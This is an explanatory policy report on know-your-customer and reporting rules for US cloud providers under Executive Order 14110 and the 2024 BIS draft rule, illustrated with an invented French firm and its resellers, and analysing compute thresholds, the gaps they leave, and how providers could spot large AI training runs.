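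*Governing Through the Cloud* raises concerns about who would oversee the providers, some of which have a large financial stake in their customers. Microsoft, for example, built a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced chips exclusively for OpenAI. An identity check there would be pointless, since Microsoft knows who its customer is, but both companies profit from rapid progress and might agree to hide a violation. The paper therefore proposes outside inspections, whistleblower protection and possibly licences for providers, along with limits on the closest partnerships.

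The researchers confined their argument to advanced AI and did not defend the proposed rule's plan to verify every foreign cloud customer. They noted that NSTAC, a presidential advisory committee, had doubted such checks would reduce hacking. They described the roles they proposed for compute providers as a concept for debate rather than a finished policy.

### Would customers get around the checks?

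Egan and Heim expected some customers to stay below the threshold at each provider by splitting the training of an AI model between them. This resembles structuring in banking, where people divide their money into smaller amounts to avoid the reports that US banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000 in a day.

Splitting a training run between distant data centres at the same time is awkward because the chips need very fast connections to one another. Using one data centre after another is easier. A customer could use 48,000 H100s for 15 days at each of four providers, and each provider would see only a quarter of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes measuring the speed of computation as well as the total. Each provider would then notice that the customer was computing fast enough to cross the threshold in two months, even though it left after 15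 days.

Heim and Egan also wanted providers to exchange information about customers approaching the threshold. Antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, so Heim and Egan recommended private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies identify the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

This would work only if a customer used the same identity everywhere. If Halden rented from one provider under its own name and from another through a shell company, the two lists would not match unless they included the firms' real owners. The researchers hoped that the Treasury's ownership reports, due to start in January 2024, would make this information easier to get. US companies are now exempt from filing these reports, so providers would have to rely more on what customers told them.

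In response to complaints about cost, Heim and Egan said they expected very few cloud customers to approach 10²⁶ operations in the next few years, so providers would have far fewer customers to check than financial companies do. Financial companies in the United States and Canada, which have to check every customer, spent an estimated $56.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022.

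That argument holds only if officials keep raising the threshold. At 2023 rental prices, the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would have paid for about 28 runs of that size. A threshold frozen at 10²⁶ would now cover much more than the handful of projects the researchers had in mind. Raising it would keep costs down, but would also exempt models the researchers considered dangerous enough to check in 2023.

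Heim and Egan also considered the objection that the scheme duplicated what companies already did, since no provider signs a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars without investigating the customer. They replied that some companies do only what the law requires, and that private checks do not give the government consistent reports. A provider's own investigation is also likely to focus on whether the customer can pay.

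CSET's researchers were more sceptical about restricting Chinese customers at all. In their *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, they told BIS that the benefits would be limited while the gap between the chips available in China and elsewhere remained fairly small. They also said restrictions would send customers to foreign competitors, encourage China to become self-sufficient and leave the US government knowing less about Chinese AI. They thought that if BIS went ahead anyway, success would depend heavily on how well providers knew their customers.

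Heim and Egan shared most of these concerns, so they wanted the scheme to check many more customers than it blocked. Checks can also drive customers abroad, but Heim and Egan expected privacy laws and the need for nearby data centres to slow this at first. In the longer run, they relied on other countries adopting similar rules. They also warned that American companies might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners to escape the scheme.

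### Proposals since 2025

More recent proposals treat KYC as part of broader plans for the cloud industry or for competition with China. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a Vanderbilt University paper, lists it with data portability, limits on foreign ownership and other ways to regulate a market that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet dominate. Egan, who had moved to CNAS, later urged the government to spread and secure US AI infrastructure through partnerships with other countries, according to CNAS (2025).

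In spring 2026, a visiting fellow at CNAS argued for KYC in *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, under which providers would verify who was using their infrastructure and report that information to federal authorities. The fellow cited Shenzhen University, which used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. The case came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

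This plan looks broader than Egan and Heim's, because the fellow gives no compute threshold and does not limit reports to high-risk customers. The fellow argues that the plan is not surveillance, because the government would learn who customers were but not what they were doing, and compares it to banking. That comparison is not very reassuring, because banks send the government secret reports about particular transactions, which many people would call surveillance even if they thought it justified.

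The fellow also sees KYC as the starting point for enforcing the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS control chip rentals as it controls chip exports. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the Institute for Security and Technology expected the bill to require more KYC.

Noah Tan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, is more cautious in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). Tan points out that customers can split their work, hide behind shell companies and disguise their location. BIS already struggles to enforce its controls on physical chips, so most of the vetting would fall to providers. Foreign data centres might respond by buying Chinese chips. Letting Chinese companies stay on American clouds may also help US intelligence agencies learn what those companies are building.

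If the government does restrict access, Tan would apply strict KYC requirements to organisations on the Entity List and their affiliates, and audit customers who exceed a compute threshold. The first measure is somewhat circular, because a provider has to investigate a customer's owners to learn that the customer is an affiliate. Providers would therefore have to rely heavily on the threshold to decide which customers to investigate.

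Two of Tan's cases show how much would depend on where officials set the threshold. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. If each chip can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that speed, Tencent would reach 10²⁶ operations in about three months, while INF Tech would need a year and a half. A scheme that bound only American providers would not have covered Tencent's Japanese supplier at any threshold.

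## What did Executive Order 14110 ask cloud providers to report about AI training?

Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers report foreign customers who used their computers to train very large AI models. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, the same month that Egan and Heim published their scheme. Egan and Heim wanted providers to check large American customers too, but Biden limited the providers' reports to foreigners and had AI developers report on themselves. Providers would only have had to report these customers, and could have kept serving them without the government's permission. Commerce drafted the necessary regulation but never finalized it, so no provider has had to file a report.

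### The cloud provisions

Section 4.2(c) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to propose a regulation requiring cloud providers to report whenever a foreign person did business with them to train a large AI model whose abilities might help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Each report had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. The Secretary could ask for more information, decide which models counted, and revise that decision later.

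An American provider may never deal with a foreign reseller's customers. The order therefore told Commerce to make providers cut off any foreign reseller that did not report the same kind of training run. The reseller would report to the provider, which would pass the report to Commerce. The US government has little power over foreign resellers, but it can regulate the American companies they depend on. Section 4.2(d) separately covered identity checks by resellers.

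The order refers to hacking because Biden issued the cloud provisions under the 2015 emergency over foreign cyberattacks. He gave the Secretary the powers of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to carry them out. In his letter to Congress, published as *House Document 118-75*, Biden explained the new requirements as a response to that emergency and to "developments in associated technologies".

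The order tied cloud providers' reports to cyberattacks, which left a gap for biological models. For AI developers, it set a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because even a fairly small model of this kind might help somebody design a pathogen. The cloud provisions had no such lower threshold. A foreign laboratory could have trained a biological model with 10²⁴ operations on American servers without anyone reporting it, while an American company would have had to report the same model.

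### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(a) applied to the companies building the models. It rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from businesses to judge whether American industry can support the national defence. Developers had to describe:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns during training, and how they protected those;
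- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a model's dangerous abilities and flaws.

Until the government issued guidance on such tests, developers had to report any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, found and exploited weaknesses in software, or could copy itself. Anyone who acquired or owned a sufficiently powerful computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. This included cloud providers, which would have reported a cluster's location to Commerce under section 4.2(a) and, under section 4.2(c), which foreigners were training large models on it.

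| | Cloud providers, section 4.2(c) | AI developers, section 4.2(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose training they report | Foreign customers' | Their own |
| Legal basis | IEEPA and the 2015 cyber emergency | Defense Production Act |
| Interim threshold for a model | More than 10²⁶ operations, on a single cluster able to perform 10²⁰ a second | More than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data is mainly biological |
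| Safety test results | Not required | Required |

The Defense Production Act also allowed Commerce to move faster. It lets the government obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so BIS did not need a new regulation to begin. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On the same day, two days before the order's deadline, it filed the cloud rule for publication as a draft open to comment, so cloud companies did not yet have to comply.

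The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published by BIS that September, proposed replacing the survey with regular reports. Every quarter, American developers would tell BIS about any training run above 10²⁶ operations they planned to conduct in the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

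BIS expected the proposal to affect at most 15 companies, all well funded, and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. That would be a trivial cost for a company that can afford a training run of this size. The sensitivity of the information was a bigger concern, since it would cover unreleased models and the security measures protecting them. BIS asked for advice on how to collect and store it safely.

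The proposal has stalled. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 immediately halted its requirements for AI developers. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department's spring 2025 agenda still listed the reporting rule as awaiting a final version. The listing is weak evidence that anyone was working on the rule, since an agency can leave a dormant rule on its agenda. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the proposal as not finalized in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A later administration could still use the Defense Production Act to revive the proposal.

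### Working through the threshold

The order included a temporary definition of the models that cloud providers would report, to apply until the Secretary wrote another. Training had to take more than 10²⁶ operations. It also had to take place on a cluster that met three conditions:

- all the machines were in a single data centre;
- network links faster than 100 gigabits a second connected them, directly or through other machines in the cluster;
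- together they had a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations a second.

At full speed, a cluster that just met the last condition would reach the threshold in less than two weeks:

10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, the cluster needs 100,000 of them:

10²⁰ operations per second ÷ 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip = 100,000 chips

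In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 40 percent of full speed, the same run would take 29 days.

#### Would a slower cluster escape?

It would, because the order required both the large number of operations and the fast cluster. A customer could do exactly the same amount of training on fewer chips and stay outside the definition:

| Chips | Theoretical operations per second | Days to reach 10²⁶ at 40 percent of full speed | Fast enough to count? |
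|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10²⁰ | 29 | Yes |
| 90,000 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 32 | No |
| 48,000 | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 60 | No |
| 25,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 116 | No |

Renting 90,000 chips instead of 100,000 would delay the model by only three days. It would not cost much more either, because the customer would pay for the same number of chip-hours.

Heim and Egan use the 48,000-chip order in the table as an example of one too large for a provider to overlook. The temporary definition would not have required the provider to report it.

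The order did not specify which numerical precision to use when rating chips. The table assumes 16-bit numbers, but an H100 works about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers. At that faster rating, 48,000 H100s have a theoretical speed of about 9.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, still just below the threshold.

The order's term "a computing cluster" is also ambiguous. Suppose a provider has 150,000 connected chips in one building and rents 48,000 of them to a foreign customer. The customer's run counts if the cluster is the whole installation, but not if it is only the part the customer rents. A provider that wanted to avoid paperwork would choose the narrower reading.

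A customer could also use 60,000 chips in each of two data centres. Together the chips would be fast enough, but they would not be in a single data centre. This was already a realistic way to train a large model. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023.

Developers could not use either method to avoid their own reporting requirements. Section 4.2(b) set separate reporting thresholds for models and computing clusters, so developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, however slowly they trained it.

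It was reasonable to include speed in the cloud definition, because speed helps to distinguish training from other uses. About 8,000 H100s running for a year at 40 percent of full speed also perform 10²⁶ operations, and a customer might use them only to answer questions from chatbot users. A provider that looked only at the total could mistake this for training. Few customers would pay for 100,000 tightly connected chips to run a chatbot. But the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second was too high if Commerce also wanted reports of every training run above 10²⁶ operations.

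BIS corrected some of these problems in its September 2024 proposal for developers. It dropped the requirement that a cluster be in one data centre and raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and excluded "sparsity", a technique of skipping zeros that can double a chip's advertised speed. BIS did not make the same changes for cloud providers.

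#### How many models have crossed it?

When BIS wrote the developers' proposal, it thought the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The first model known to exceed it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Trump had revoked the order in January, so no model publicly known to exceed the threshold came out while the order was in force, although xAI may have done much of Grok-3's training before the revocation.

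In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 10 models would have passed 10²⁶ operations by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These forecasts are based on past trends and are very uncertain. Under different assumptions about investment and the number of developers, the 2027 figure ranges from about 10 to about 80. The forecasts cover only notable, publicly known models, and count a model and its later refinements as one.

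Cloud providers would probably not have had to report most of these models. The provision would have applied only to foreign developers who rented from Americans or from foreign resellers of American services. Grok-3, for example, would not have been reported, because xAI is an American company and trained the model on its own chips. The total still indicates how quickly the threshold would have covered more than a few exceptional projects.

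### What the proposed rule added

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2024 draft would have required providers to report any AI model that had the technical features of a "dual-use foundation model", or other "technical parameters of concern", and whose capabilities could help with cyberattacks. The draft's definition of such a model did not include a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and was useful in many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

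BIS's list of cyberattacks included finding weaknesses in software and controlling hacked computers remotely, but also tricking people into revealing information and spreading misinformation. Almost any capable language model can write a convincing fraudulent email, so this part of the definition would exclude very few of them.

Technical conditions that Commerce planned to publish later in separate notices would therefore have determined in practice what providers had to report. BIS suggested that one condition might be the amount of compute used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Using separate notices would let Commerce respond quickly as AI improved, but a company reading the draft could not tell how many customers it would have to report.

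BIS called these notices "interpretive rules" but also said they would be binding. Under US administrative law, an agency can usually issue an interpretive rule without consulting the public, because such a rule is supposed to explain an existing duty, not create a new one. A notice that determined which customers a company must report, with criminal penalties for wilful violations, would arguably create a new duty, so providers might have had good grounds to challenge it in court.

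#### What the provider had to know

Section 7.308 of the proposed rule would have required providers to report any covered transaction they had "knowledge" of. BIS defined knowledge much as it does in its export-control rules, to include both certainty that a fact is true and awareness of a high probability that it is. Officials could infer that awareness if a provider consciously disregarded the evidence or deliberately avoided it.

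Suppose Halden Analytics, the imaginary firm from earlier sections, is French. It tells an American provider's sales team that it plans a training run well above the threshold, and a manager asks the team not to tell the lawyers. The provider would still count as knowing about the planned run. That standard would have reduced the problem CSET found in existing law, under which a provider could lower its legal risk by not asking questions.

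If Halden said nothing and its orders looked normal, the provider would not have broken this standard by failing to investigate. Section 7.308 lists no checks that a provider must run on its customers' work. But BIS wrote, when explaining the penalties, that a provider would be in violation if it "knows or should know" of such a transaction. "Should know" sounds closer to carelessness than to deliberate avoidance, and a cautious company would probably have prepared for the stricter reading.

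The definition of a covered transaction was broad too. It applied to foreigners and to anybody acting for them, and it was enough that a deal "could result" in somebody training a covered model. BIS gave four examples:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a covered model on an American provider's computers.
- An American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own cloud, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model.
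- An American company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign client, but learns after training starts that the model will meet the conditions. The transaction becomes reportable at that point.
- An American company trains a covered model for a foreign client on computers in a building that belongs to someone else. The company doing the training must report it.

The second example matters because cloud companies often invest in AI developers this way. Without it, a provider might have argued that the credits were part of an investment and that it had not sold the developer any computing.

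#### What the report contained

The order required only the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. BIS wanted much more. The provider would have to supply the customer's name, address, beneficial owners, email address, telephone number and means of payment, along with the network addresses from which it used the account and the times it did so. For a company, the report would also state where the request to train the model came from. About the training run itself, the provider would report:

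- the estimated number of operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- training practices, including the main type of AI chip;
- the customer's policies for storing the model's weights and controlling access to them;
- any security breach or insider incident in the past four years that had exposed the weights or source code, or caused other serious damage.

A provider could estimate the number of operations from its own records and would know which chips it had supplied. It would have to ask the customer about past security breaches, which the customer might not want to admit. The provider would still have to certify that the whole report was "true, correct, and complete". It would also have to correct any mistake within 15 days of learning of it.

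The report would not automatically cover the model's purpose, its training data or the results of any safety tests. Officials would know who was training a large model and roughly how large it was, but would have little evidence of whether it was dangerous. They could ask follow-up questions, and the provider would have to answer within 15 days, again probably with the customer's help.

#### When the report was due

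The provider would have to report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. If Halden signed a contract on 1 March for 110,000 chips from 1 April, the report would be due on 16 March, before training began. If the provider learned what Halden was doing only after training had started, the report might arrive too late to matter, because Halden would need only 26 days to reach 10²⁶ operations with the chips running at 40 percent of full speed.

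Resellers would also have 15 days to report to the American provider, which would have to forward the report to Commerce within 30 days of the original transaction. The draft's deadlines were inconsistent. If Halden signed with a foreign reseller on 1 March and the reseller discovered the training run on 15 April, the reseller would have until 30 April to report it, but the provider's deadline would have passed on 31 March.

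If a provider found evidence that a reseller was not reporting, it would have to notify the reseller and ask for proof of a fix. If the reseller did not fix the problem, the provider would have to suspend service until it received adequate assurances. The draft set no deadline for any of these steps, so a reseller might have been able to delay suspension until its customer had finished training.

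BIS planned to let providers with strong anti-abuse programmes apply for exemptions from the identity checks, but not from these reports. An exempt provider would still need to know which of its largest customers were foreign.

### Could a provider recognise such a run?

A cloud provider could easily recognise an honest customer's training run, because somebody who orders 100,000 connected chips will normally explain what they are for. The difficult cases involve customers who say little or lie.

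#### Invoices and chip counts

Invoices do not show how efficiently a customer used its chips, and that efficiency can determine whether a training run exceeds the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 H100s for 30 days. If it uses 16-bit numbers at 30 percent of the chips' peak speed for that format, it performs about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations. If it uses 8-bit numbers at 50 percent of peak speed, it performs about 1.3 × 10²⁶. The invoice would be the same, but only the second run would exceed the threshold.

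The provider could deal with this uncertainty by assuming the highest plausible figure, and the words "could result" would encourage it to do so. But if Commerce had kept the 10²⁶ total and dropped the speed condition, even modest contracts could have qualified. A foreign customer could reach the threshold in a year with 8,000 H100s, or with about 3,600 newer chips 2.25 times as fast. Providers would then have had to find out what these customers were doing or report many who were not training anything large.

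#### What network traffic reveals

The provider also runs the network between the chips and can measure how much data passes through it without reading the data. In conventional training, thousands of chips work on the same model and repeatedly combine their results, so traffic between them rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The cluster's power use often follows the same rhythm. The customer also saves large copies of the unfinished model from time to time in case something fails.

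A chatbot service produces a different pattern. Small groups of chips answer separate requests, so they exchange less data with the rest of the cluster. More of the traffic goes to and from the internet, and it usually increases when users are awake. A provider that saw 50,000 chips exchanging data in step for a month, with hardly any outside traffic, would have good reason to suspect a large training run.

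A customer could make these signs less reliable by running other jobs on some of the chips or sending meaningless data between them, although both would waste expensive computing time. A customer that rents whole machines and installs its own operating system also gives the provider less information about what the software is doing. Encryption can hide the data, the model and the code, and a company with trade secrets should use it for that purpose.

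Providers can also learn little about the model itself from traffic patterns. A provider might be confident that a customer was training a large model without knowing whether it had 20 billion parameters or was trained on broad data. It could not confidently tell a chatbot from a weather model. If Commerce had defined covered models by operations and hardware alone, providers would not have needed to know these things, but they would also have reported some harmless models. BIS asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model, but did not suggest any.

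#### Splitting the work

Providers would find it harder to recognise a training run spread across several locations. Slow connections between distant sites make such runs difficult with conventional methods, but newer methods let each group of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates. This greatly reduces traffic between sites, although it can make training less efficient and has been tested less on the largest models.

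If a customer used such a method with three providers, each would see a medium-sized cluster that occasionally sent a large file elsewhere. Many ordinary businesses also send large files when they make backups. Section 7.308 would not have required providers to compare their records, so each might have lacked enough evidence to file a report. Even if one reported its share, officials would need reports from the others to calculate the full size of the run.

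#### More compute after pre-training

Developers now devote more of their computing to the stages after pre-training, particularly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The draft cloud rule's definition of training covered these stages, but BIS also suggested basing the threshold on pre-training alone. A model that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would exceed the 10²⁶ threshold only if both counted. In its proposal for developers, BIS explicitly counted reinforcement learning from human feedback as training.

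Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognise from network traffic. The model spends much of its time producing attempted answers, much as it does when serving users. Separate groups of chips can produce these attempts with little communication between them, so the customer does not need all its chips in one tightly connected cluster.

A foreign developer could also pre-train a model on its own chips at home and rent American ones only for reinforcement learning, or start with a model that someone else had trained and released. Epoch AI counts two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, as one because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The order applied to a model that "requires" more than 10²⁶ operations, which could count every stage of its training. But a provider that rented out chips only for the later stage would have no record of the earlier operations.

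## What would the 2024 rule have required when a foreign customer opened an account?

The proposed rule would have required a cloud company to identify a foreign customer, and whoever owned or controlled it, before opening an account. The company would have had to keep its records for two years after the account closed or fell out of use. If the customer bought from a foreign reseller, the reseller would have made the checks, and its American provider would have had to drop it if it failed to do so. The rule set no minimum order, so a foreigner renting one small server would have had to give the same basic details as one renting 10,000 AI chips.

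The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the proposal on 29 January 2024. In the preamble, BIS explained its choices and asked the public for advice. The draft regulation follows in sections 7.300 to 7.310, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces. The preamble and the regulation differ in several places, and there the regulation matters more because companies would have had to obey it.

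In this invented example, Halden Analytics, the French firm from the previous section, now wants a single server for its website. Claire Morel owns 30 percent of Halden, and four investors own 17.5 percent each. Marc Aubry runs the firm but owns none of it. Halden orders the server from Veldhost, a Dutch reseller that has an account with Larkspur, an American cloud company.

### Which companies and services did it cover?

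The proposed rule defined a US provider as any US person offering an infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) product. That would have included Larkspur and any American company that only resold Larkspur's servers. Small firms would have had no general exemption, but an American reseller could, with Larkspur's agreement, have adopted Larkspur's Customer Identification Program (CIP) instead of writing its own.

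Larkspur's foreign subsidiaries would not have counted as US providers. Companies had told Commerce in 2021 that including them would go beyond President Trump's order, and BIS left them out. If an Irish subsidiary of Larkspur ran its own data centre in Dublin, Halden could have rented a server there without any check under the rule. If the subsidiary instead sold space on Larkspur's servers in Virginia, it would probably have counted as a foreign reseller, and Larkspur would have had to make it identify its customers.

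The proposed rule defined an IaaS product broadly enough to cover free trials, content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution. Film studios had asked Commerce to cover domain registrars too, but the definition left out domain name registration because a registrar sells the customer a name and no computing. A hacker preparing an attack would therefore have faced an identity check when renting a server but not when registering a domain.

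BIS wrote in the preamble that the definition includes every service whose customer does not control the underlying hardware, which would cover web-based email. But the text of the proposed regulation covers only services on which customers can run software they choose, so an email company would have had a good argument that the rule did not apply to it.

### Why would Americans have to answer questions?

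The draft required every CIP to include a way to find out whether each new customer, and each of its beneficial owners, was a US person, because a provider cannot tell a customer's nationality from a sign-up page. ITIF had warned in 2021 that foreign hackers would simply claim to be American.

Morel counts as a beneficial owner because her 30 percent is above the 25 percent threshold, and Aubry probably counts because he runs the firm. The investors do not count unless one has another power, such as a veto over the budget, that amounts to substantial control.

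The draft had no method for counting shares held through other companies. Suppose Morel's 30 percent belongs to a family company that she and two sisters own equally. Under FinCEN's method for banks, each sister would count as owning 10 percent, which is below the threshold. Under the BIS draft, a sister who managed the family company might still "control" the whole 30 percent.

One foreign owner would have been enough to bring an American company under the rule. If Halden were a Delaware company with all its staff in Boston, its account would still have needed checks as long as Morel was a French citizen living in Lyon. The rule would not have applied if she were an American citizen living in Lyon and everyone else involved was American.

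The regulation differs slightly from the plan in the preamble, which was to question everybody but verify only foreigners. Its list of compulsory details applies only to foreign customers and owners, so it is looser than the plan in letting each provider decide what to ask the rest. But it is stricter about verification, because it requires "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claims to be a US person. A provider probably could not do that without checking something, such as the company's registration or the owner's driving licence.

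The requirement would do little to stop a hacker using a stolen American identity. BIS asked the public whether the details it planned to collect would let providers tell foreigners from Americans, so it was not sure itself.

### What would Halden have to hand over?

Halden is openly French, so Veldhost would have had to obtain most of the details named in the 2021 order: name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and a log of the network addresses used for the account. The draft would also have required the source of payment, any other names Halden has done business under, the country whose law it exists under, the places it will use the server from and the names of its beneficial owners.

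Morel and Aubry would have had to supply the same kinds of detail about themselves, though the list suits them poorly, since Morel may never pay for the server or log in to it. The access log would also be impossible to provide on time, because the draft lists it among the information to obtain before opening an account, when nobody has yet used it. BIS presumably meant providers to start the log once the account was open, since the draft connects it with "ongoing verification" of who controls the account.

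BIS left out the national identification number, which the 2021 order had required. After reading the public's comments, BIS concluded that verifying these numbers would be too burdensome and was not needed to establish identity. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024) compares the proposal with the rules for banks and points out that banks collect both an identification number and an individual's date of birth. The BIS list has neither, so Veldhost might struggle to tell this Claire Morel from another woman of the same name.

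### How would Veldhost check the answers?

Veldhost's CIP would have to specify whether the company relied on documents, other methods or both. If it used documents, Halden might send an extract from the French company register, and Morel and Aubry might send scans of their passports. The CIP would have to state which documents Veldhost accepted and how its staff established that they were valid. If Veldhost used other methods, it might look Halden up in the register or compare the address Halden gave with the one on file at its card issuer. The draft left these choices to Veldhost, provided that the CIP described the methods and that they suited the company's size, services, customers and risks.

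The methods had to be good enough for Veldhost to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew each customer's true identity, the same test that banks apply. This test applies more to the procedure than to the result. Veldhost would probably have complied if it followed a sound procedure and an excellent forgery still fooled it, but it would not have complied if it accepted any image file as a passport.

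If the usual methods failed or left Veldhost unsure who a corporate customer such as Halden was, the draft rule would have required Veldhost to find out more about the individuals behind the company, including those with authority to sign for it.

#### What if it could not verify an owner?

Suppose the scan of Morel's passport is illegible. The draft contradicted itself on what Halden could do before verification was complete. One paragraph required Veldhost to have procedures for verifying customers and their owners before opening an account, but the next required it to set terms for using an account while verification continued, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring.

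Banks may open an account before verifying the customer, though Mayer Brown reports that they typically restrict it until they have done so. BIS asked the public whether cloud providers should have similar freedom. Much of the appeal of renting a server is that it is ready within minutes, so the answer would have mattered more to an honest customer like Halden than almost anything else in the draft. It would also have mattered to hackers, who can do a good deal of damage with a server in a day.

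Veldhost would have had to state in its CIP when it would refuse the account, close it or place it under extra monitoring if it could not verify Morel. The draft did not flatly require closure, but for every unverified foreign account, a provider would have had to tell Commerce the date it would close the account if nothing changed and how it would stop the customer from opening another. A provider planning to leave the account open indefinitely would have had difficulty filling in that form.

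The CIP would also have had to provide a remedy for honest customers who failed the check or whose identity someone else had used to open an account. The draft did not specify the remedy.

### Who would keep the file?

The file on Halden would contain everything Halden had supplied, a copy or description of each document, the methods and results of any other checks, and an explanation of how Veldhost had resolved any discrepancy. If Halden's website address belonged to a different company, for example, Veldhost would have to record why it accepted Halden anyway.

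The provider would have to keep the file for at least two years after the account was closed or last accessed. The draft did not specify which date applied if they differed. If Halden left its server account open but unused for three years, the provider could arguably have deleted the file by then. BIS asked whether a foreigner who returned to such an account should have to identify themselves again. Banks must keep identifying information for five years after an account closes, according to Mayer Brown.

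These records were mainly for investigators, who could ask for them after an attack. Providers would have sent Commerce a description of their procedures and some statistics, but kept the records of ordinary customers' names and passports themselves. Only the separate AI training reports would routinely have named customers. The law firm DWT therefore overstated what the draft required when it described the CIP as a procedure for "identifying and reporting foreign customers to Commerce".

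The draft is less clear about whether Larkspur or Veldhost would hold Halden's file. It required foreign resellers to have procedures for creating and keeping records, and it required US providers to retain the records for two years. Read literally, the retention requirement included the records of customers who bought from resellers, but no clause required Veldhost to send Halden's file to Larkspur. If Veldhost kept the only copy in the Netherlands, American investigators might still have had to ask the Dutch government for help, which was one of the problems that led to the 2021 order. The rule would still have made it more likely that the file existed.

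The definition of a CIP also mentions telling customers about the disclosure of their information, but Section 7.302, which lists what a CIP must contain, does not cover this.

### What would Larkspur owe for its reseller?

Because Veldhost was a foreign customer with a Larkspur account, Larkspur would have had to verify the identities of Veldhost and its beneficial owners. Larkspur would also have had to ensure that Veldhost ran a written CIP for customers such as Halden, which was also foreign. If Commerce asked for that CIP, Larkspur would have had ten calendar days to provide a copy.

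As DWT notes, only the American provider could have enforced these duties against a foreign reseller. Larkspur would have needed to write the threat of termination into its contract with Veldhost, and might have had to renegotiate existing contracts.

Suppose Larkspur learns on 1 June that Veldhost has been accepting illegible passports. The draft would have required Larkspur to "take steps" to close Veldhost's account and to report any suspected hacking to the authorities. Once Larkspur knew that Veldhost had not fixed the problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 calendar days, so if it established this on 1 July, the deadline would be 31 July. The draft set no deadline for Veldhost to fix the problem, so Larkspur would have had to decide how long to wait.

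The preamble is harsher. In it, BIS wrote that a provider must terminate the relationship within 30 days of receiving evidence that a reseller had failed to maintain or carry out its CIP, and did not mention a chance to fix the failure. The regulation also had a second ground for termination, which applied if continuing the relationship "otherwise increases the risk" of misuse. This ground was very open-ended, because almost any reseller adds some risk. A cautious provider might have concluded that small foreign resellers were not worth keeping, and their honest customers, including Halden, would have had to find another supplier.

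Halden's ownership could also change after the account opened. Section 7.303 would have required Veldhost to make customers report new beneficial owners and to recheck their details periodically. However, Section 7.302's list of what a foreign reseller's CIP must contain omits the paragraph with these duties. BIS would have needed to correct the cross-reference in a final rule.

### What would Larkspur report each year?

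Larkspur would have had to send Commerce a certification form describing its CIP, and then an updated one every year. A new provider would have had to file before supplying its first foreign customer. The form asked for:

- the tools Larkspur used to verify foreigners, and to detect hacking and large AI training runs;
- its number of employees and customers, and a description of its foreign business;
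- a list of all its foreign resellers;
- the number of foreign accounts it had not verified, with its plan for each.

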